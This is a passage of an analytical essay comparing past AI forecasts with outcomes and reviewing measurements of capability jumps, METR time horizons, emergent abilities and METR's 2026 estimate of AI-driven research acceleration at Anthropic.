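In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's milestones in March 2023 and concluded that the experts had done fairly well. They had expected nine milestones to be met by then, and he judged that ten had been. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 50% longer, and 0.29 if they had expected shorter times by the same factor. As of early 2023, there was no sign that the researchers had systematically underestimated the pace of progress.

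However, a score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by giving every milestone a 50% chance. If Levermore scored all 32 milestones, someone who knew only that about ten would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. The experts didn't know that number in advance, so they deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right, but they seem to have had limited success in predicting which milestones would come first. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the analysis, described it as a quick blog post with somewhat subjective verdicts. Revised verdicts on two milestones had already moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

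Forecasts for individual tasks erred in both directions. The 2016 respondents thought a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, yet the 2023 survey still listed laundry among the things AI might do in the next ten years. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in about 2050. That date looks far too late after AI's gold medals at the school Olympiad in 2025, although the Putnam covers more advanced material. The 2023 respondents' date of about 2045 for AI that proves theorems fit for top journals also looks far too late, given how many open mathematical questions AI systems had settled by August 2026.

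### The effect of wording

The dates in the last two columns of the table were almost 70 years apart in 2023 and still 56 years apart in 2024. They should be close together, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question follows several about particular jobs, which may make respondents think harder about the obstacles. Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to ignore adoption.

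The jobs included "AI researcher", the most important one for a takeoff. In 2016, respondents thought it would take 80 to 124 years to automate their own profession, depending on the region where they had studied. In the same survey, they estimated that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. Together, the answers imply that machines will outperform people at every task several decades before they can do AI research, which is itself a set of tasks. These estimates contradict each other, so at least one of the averages does not reflect a considered opinion.

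The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents name the year by which an event has a given probability, and the other half give the probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The survey averages the two with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

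Forecasts also vary with who answers. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' method because of misunderstandings. Her point about the sampling is fair. The 2016 invitation did not mention the subject, which made it harder for enthusiasts to self-select, and the team found only small demographic differences between people who replied and people who didn't. As Portfolio notes, the latest round is likely to include too few researchers from the leading companies, a gap that has probably grown since 2016 because those companies publish less than they used to.

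The omission of company researchers could matter for takeoff forecasts in particular. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have reasons to believe in what they are building. A survey that reached more of them would give earlier dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

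### Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament

The best-known forecasting miss on a benchmark comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a forecasting company. One question was about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then scored 6.9%, and the combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. On the last day of that month, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%.

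The forecasters had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Their four-year forecast put that score about three years too late. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. Results on the two computer vision questions were much closer to the forecasts, and progress on one of them was slightly slower than expected. Both big surprises involved language models, so they are better evidence about that technology than about AI forecasting in general.

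In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biology or "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well on short-range questions about world events. They went through four stages of individual forecasting and group discussion, and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to the institute, they made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

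By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Minerva's result had appeared early in the tournament, so participants could have learned from the 2021 forecasters' mistake, but they still guessed too low.

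According to an automated summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because its forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. Both groups were well below that. But there were only a few AI questions, and the same improvement in language models decided most of them, so the low averages may reflect one large surprise rather than several independent ones.

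The superforecasters' usual approach is probably part of the explanation. They tend to start from how often something has happened before and to expect slow change, which works well for elections and wars but worked badly for AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. It is harder to say whether it would also work badly for a takeoff, because these forecasters have had good reasons to doubt predictions of sudden upheaval in most other fields.

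### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, began collecting forecasts for the year ahead. It drew 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most of those who had worked in or studied AI had done so for five years or less. The participants were unusually ready to believe in rapid progress, so their underestimates are more interesting than those of sceptics.

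Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The revenue figures are run rates.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
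| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

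The first two forecasts were very close, but they are less impressive than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so later respondents had a much smaller increase left to predict. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and a rival model might have scored higher. Epoch AI issued a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so it was partly luck that the forecast came within one percentage point of the score on the old version.

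SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. An audit OpenAI released in February 2026 makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of all 500, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored below the forecast of 88%.

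The benchmark forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, where many respondents had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because an AI that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention. A similar worry may have affected the forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened, giving a mean Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. Three questions are too few to show much, but these forecasts differ noticeably from the benchmark forecasts.

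Revenue was the biggest surprise, mainly because it grew almost fivefold, faster than even enthusiasts thought likely. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but tripling the starting total of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024 that was out of date by December. Some respondents may also have confused a run rate with revenue booked over the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly showed this.

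This error is more relevant to predictions that a lab will collapse than to predictions of takeoff. To predict when a company will run out of money, a forecaster has to assume a rate of revenue growth, and a well-informed crowd had just been wrong about that rate by a wide margin. But the crowd was forecasting only sales, which don't show whether the companies can cover their costs.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a slight advantage for the later group that was not statistically significant. AI Digest opened a similar survey for 2026. If it follows the same plan, its questions will resolve at the end of December, so as of 4 December 2026 it is too early to say whether the same crowd has done better.

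### The latest dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the panel collects specific forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public and checks them over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reported a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. AGI here means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

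The experts behind these medians disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). On most questions, the public expects less progress than the experts, while the heads of AI companies expect far more. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to think 2050 may be too late, but it's less clear by how much, because an AI can do well on benchmarks and still be unable to replace a lawyer.

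The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its expert panel gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. It corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say that the rapid scenario best matched events. That differs from the probability of the scenario, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to see it differently, would also have answered 23%.

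Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, with about 1,900. The weakly general AI only has to pass a handful of tests, whereas the general system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model. The date for the weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and has moved much less since.

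Metaculus users have a better record on AI than the Persuasion Tournament might suggest. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones and found that the site's combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence that users tended to expect progress too soon rather than too late. None of those questions concerned anything as distant or sweeping as AGI, so the record lends only modest support to the 2032 date.

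The dates 2032, 2042 and 2050 therefore do not all refer to the same event. HLMI includes all physical work and must be cheaper than human labour, so it should arrive after AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. Yet the AI Impacts respondents, who answered more than a year before the institute's experts and had seen less impressive systems, gave a date for HLMI eight years earlier than the experts' date for AGI. Much of this gap must come from differences between the groups or in how they understood the questions.

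### Why benchmark forecasts don't test a takeoff

Forecasters have underestimated progress on language-model benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, and the AI Digest group greatly underestimated revenue. These errors don't necessarily mean that forecasters are also underestimating the chance of a fast takeoff. AI Impacts asked about that chance directly in its surveys, and the median answers hardly changed in seven years.

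| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years without changing their view of how fast AI would progress afterwards. These answers are consistent because the date and the speed are separate questions. The median respondent gave a 10% probability to a takeoff within two years of HLMI, and so should give no more than 10% to one within months. The takeoff forecasts are conditional on HLMI and have not yet been tested.

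Benchmark forecasts can't test views about takeoff, because people who disagree about takeoff can agree about next year's scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about what benchmark progress means. If both predict 80% on a coding test and the result is 80%, it doesn't favor either view. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 2021.

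Underestimates of AI progress aren't evidence that it is accelerating. If someone expects test scores to rise by 10 points a year and they rise by 20 every year, her forecasts will be further off each year even though progress is steady. An intelligence explosion requires the yearly gains to grow because AI is doing more of the research. A list of missed forecasts doesn't distinguish steady progress from an explosion, and a test with a maximum score of 100% can't show an explosion for long.

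Benchmark tasks are also much tidier than research. RE-Bench is the most relevant benchmark, since it consists of machine-learning problems and was designed to track the automation of AI research. But its tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, and few require work on several things at once. Actual AI research involves huge codebases and long periods when nobody knows whether an idea is working. Epoch AI therefore cautions that a high RE-Bench score does not mean AI can automate research.

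The surprises still make it harder to be confident that AI is decades away from doing research, and an earlier takeoff would leave less time to prepare, whatever its speed. They also weaken arguments that takeoff will be slow because mathematics or programming is especially hard for AI. They have little effect on arguments based on the supply of computer chips, the time experiments take or the difficulty of finding new ideas.

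Researchers now disagree about whether AI can already improve itself recursively, with each version helping to build a better one. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 26% thought AI already could, 21% expected it within two years and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The sample is small and may not be representative.

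## Measured jumps in capability and in the speed of AI research

To find out whether AI progress has jumped or sped up, researchers have to compare the latest results with the earlier trend, not with forecasts. AI Impacts developed a way to do this when it searched the history of technology for discontinuities.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts gathered nearly forty measures of technical progress, such as the longest bridge span and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. It extended the earlier trend for each measure as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate any jump above the trend represented. It counted a jump as robust if the earlier records formed a clear enough trend to extend.

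The ten robust jumps of more than a century's progress include the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The telegraph and the bomb relied on physical effects that earlier methods had not used. Other jumps came mainly from ambition and money. The steamship Great Eastern was far larger than any ship before it, but nobody built a larger one for about forty years. A jump can therefore be followed by a long pause instead of setting off further jumps.

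The researchers chose many of the trends because someone already suspected a jump, so the sample overstates how common jumps are in technology generally. But people also suspect jumps in AI, so it is hard to say how much to discount the result.

The same conversion works for AI. If an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year, a new model that scores 5 points above the trend for its release date is four months ahead, because 5 points is a third of a year's progress. To match the ten largest jumps in the historical study, the model would have to beat the trend by 1,500 points, or 100 years of progress.

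Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, is a real example of a jump of about this size. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own index, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, putting it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. Having one unusually strong model had not yet improved the company's other models by nearly as much.

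### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After April 2024 it rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so the pace has stayed nearly the same since the 2024 acceleration.

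In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This was a change in how people built AI systems, and such changes can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

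By contrast, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in less than six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, published this set of small interactive games in March 2026. The games have no instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best AI system at launch scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

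Both results can be true because equal gains in percentage score don't always reflect equal gains in ability. On a test that is much too hard, every model scores nearly zero, even if some are far better than others. Scores rise quickly once models reach the right level of ability, then flatten near 100%. Epoch AI allows for this in its index by assuming that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

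The leap in ARC scores looks much smaller when the scores are converted into odds. A score of 0.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, 30.16% to about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% to about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July, and grew by a little less each month from July to September. Progress was very fast, but the three results, from two companies, show no obvious break in the trend. The calculation is only a rough guide because the score isn't literally a chance of success.

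The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. This 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to Astra. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models.

AI Impacts' method can't convert the ARC result into years, because a benchmark launched in March has no earlier trend to extend. Scores on new benchmarks also tend to rise suddenly, because designers choose tasks that current models fail and developers then have a reason to work on those tasks. The ECI is a better guide to general progress, although an average can hide a sudden gain in one skill. If AI lacked only one skill needed for research, a jump in that skill could matter more than you would expect from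 the index.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the measured or estimated time a task takes a skilled person. METR runs each system on a set of tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

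METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In METR's January 2026 data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series from 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. Progress by this measure has accelerated because the doubling time fell from more than six months to about three or four. A constant doubling time would count as steady progress, even though each doubling adds more hours than the last.

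These figures are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of those 31. Even with the added tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so its reported horizon of a little over five hours might really have been twelve. In March, METR corrected its calculations and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

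METR described the time horizon of Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and it considers any longer measurement on that task suite unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how researchers extend the curve. A jump from 20 hours to 200 would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. This makes the suite less useful for detecting a takeoff, because research projects take weeks or months.

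METR has continued to test newer models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help raise the ceiling on what tests can measure, but they cost more to build and few people have time to attempt them.

A model with a high horizon also may not do work as useful as the horizon suggests. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that had passed automatic tests. The trend could still be a good guide to the rate of improvement if that proportion stayed constant, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for a day and a half.

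### Emergent abilities

Researchers had earlier argued over whether apparent jumps in AI capability came from the models or from the tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the improvement.

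Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had created many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the test gives no credit unless all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% and then 77%. With partial credit, the score rises much more smoothly. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by deliberately choosing strict scoring rules.

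This explained many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring rules. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and found that the jump then appeared at a lower level of general ability. In some cases this let them predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

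Yudkowsky's complaint that people can always find a smooth curve after the fact applies to much of the case against emergence. Snell and colleagues have a better answer to it because they used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform, though only over a modest range.

An all-or-nothing test can also be the right one, since a program with one bad line may not run and a research project with one fatal error may produce nothing of value. Even if its reliability at each step improves smoothly, AI could go from useless to useful at a long project in a short time. So although Schaeffer and colleagues weakened the claim that AI's underlying abilities jump unpredictably, their argument is little reason to expect AI's practical effects to be gradual.

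### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have begun measuring their own use of AI in research. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. It based these estimates on ratings by its own models. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. But it also reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

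Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. If programming took 30% of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the remaining 70% would still take as long as before, so the researcher would finish about 1.4 times as fast. The gain would be larger if faster programming let researchers choose different projects, such as experiments once too laborious to try, and smaller if they had to spend the saved time checking the AI's work.

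Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The argument holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when a model can write long programs so easily. Other METR researchers disagreed with Kwa.

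Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers may be badly wrong. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. On one version of the question, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these figures. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked about 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but people's ability to judge their own speed probably hasn't improved as much.

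Anthropic's February risk report, one of the main safety documents on the subject, had the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research. Part of that case was a survey of model use, which provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research.

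### The case against a self-sustaining loop in September 2026

Higher productivity is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI lets a company complete a year's worth of progress in eight months. If the next year's worth also takes eight months, progress is faster but steady. In a self-sustaining loop, the next year's worth would take less than eight months because the better AI had sped up the work again, and each later year's worth would take even less. Improvements also tend to get harder to find, so each gain in AI's help has to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next step. In a July 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed whether feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

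Until the autumn, most of the published evidence was against a loop of that strength. Todd wrote in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that AI was still short of the threshold for an explosion. Epoch AI's index had also been rising at about the same rate for two years.

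Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That estimate was a minimum, so it was weaker evidence against a doubling than a central estimate of 1.5 would have been.

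### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up work at a leading AI company. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

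METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

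Including unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration considerably. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times on a similar basis in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR got a higher figure by adding models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

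METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It considered other causes, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez reports that these may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR called substantially uncertain.

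Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The interviews suggested that AI still helped researchers far more often than it did research independently.

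METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about this several times as it got more information, and was not confident in its final assessment.

The same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

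### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published text therefore leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, as well as the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

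Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

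McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would be valuable to rivals. But readers still can't check the most important part of the argument. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. So publishing everything might have made the public estimate less certain.

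### How 2x becomes 1.7x

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that progress runs 1.7 times faster because of AI alone, a measure called AI-attributable acceleration. This result led the AI Futures Project to make its forecasts much earlier.

The calculation has to divide a doubling in speed between AI and everything else. Speed-ups multiply, so the two factors must multiply to 2. AI's 80% share is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, which matches the published 1.7. The remaining 20% is 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15. Assigning AI 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8 instead.

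The result is only as certain as its inputs. With the same 80% share, a total acceleration of 1.3 would imply 1.2 from AI, and a total of 3 would imply 2.4. With a total of 2 and a 50% share, AI's part would be 1.4.

The various figures in circulation are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 12x | How much more productive Anthropic staff felt with the best internal model |
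| About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) | METR's judgement of how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were improving in October 2026 than before October 2025 |
| 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | The rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's index, with unreleased models |
| 1.7x | Anthropic's estimate for the Haiku 5.5 system card, with fewer unreleased models |
| 1.7x | The AI Futures Project's estimate of the acceleration that AI causes |

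Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and more productive staff don't increase its supply. In a simple model that gives labour a weight of one quarter and computing power three quarters, labour would have to become more than eight times as productive to make progress 1.7 times faster. The 12-fold gain that staff reported would make it about 1.9 times faster. The weights are only illustrative, but they show how a very large gain in individual productivity can produce a modest gain in the company's overall progress.

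The 1.7 figure is consistent with an earlier finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling, because it is below 2 and describes the pace in autumn 2026 rather than the average over a year. In one of its calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the rise was steady, the average for those six months was about 1.45. A company's latest rate could therefore be close to Anthropic's threshold while its average over the preceding year was well below it.

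Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also depends on whether all progress counts or only the part caused by AI. Its benchmark scores suggest that in the past year it made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, but AI caused only part of that. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not speaking as an author of the report, thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Someone who counted only AI's contribution could reasonably disagree.

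These figures don't establish that there is a self-sustaining loop, because one year of results from one company is too little to distinguish a one-time speedup from one that keeps growing.

### Criticism of the estimate

One disputed assumption is which models to compare. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Another is that rival companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the industry-wide comparison misleading. If the estimate is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the acceleration due to AI would be only 1.3.

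METR accepted that its measure might overstate the change. The AECI consists of tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. AI can practise gradable tasks much more easily than choosing a promising research question. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if companies soon automated more of their research.

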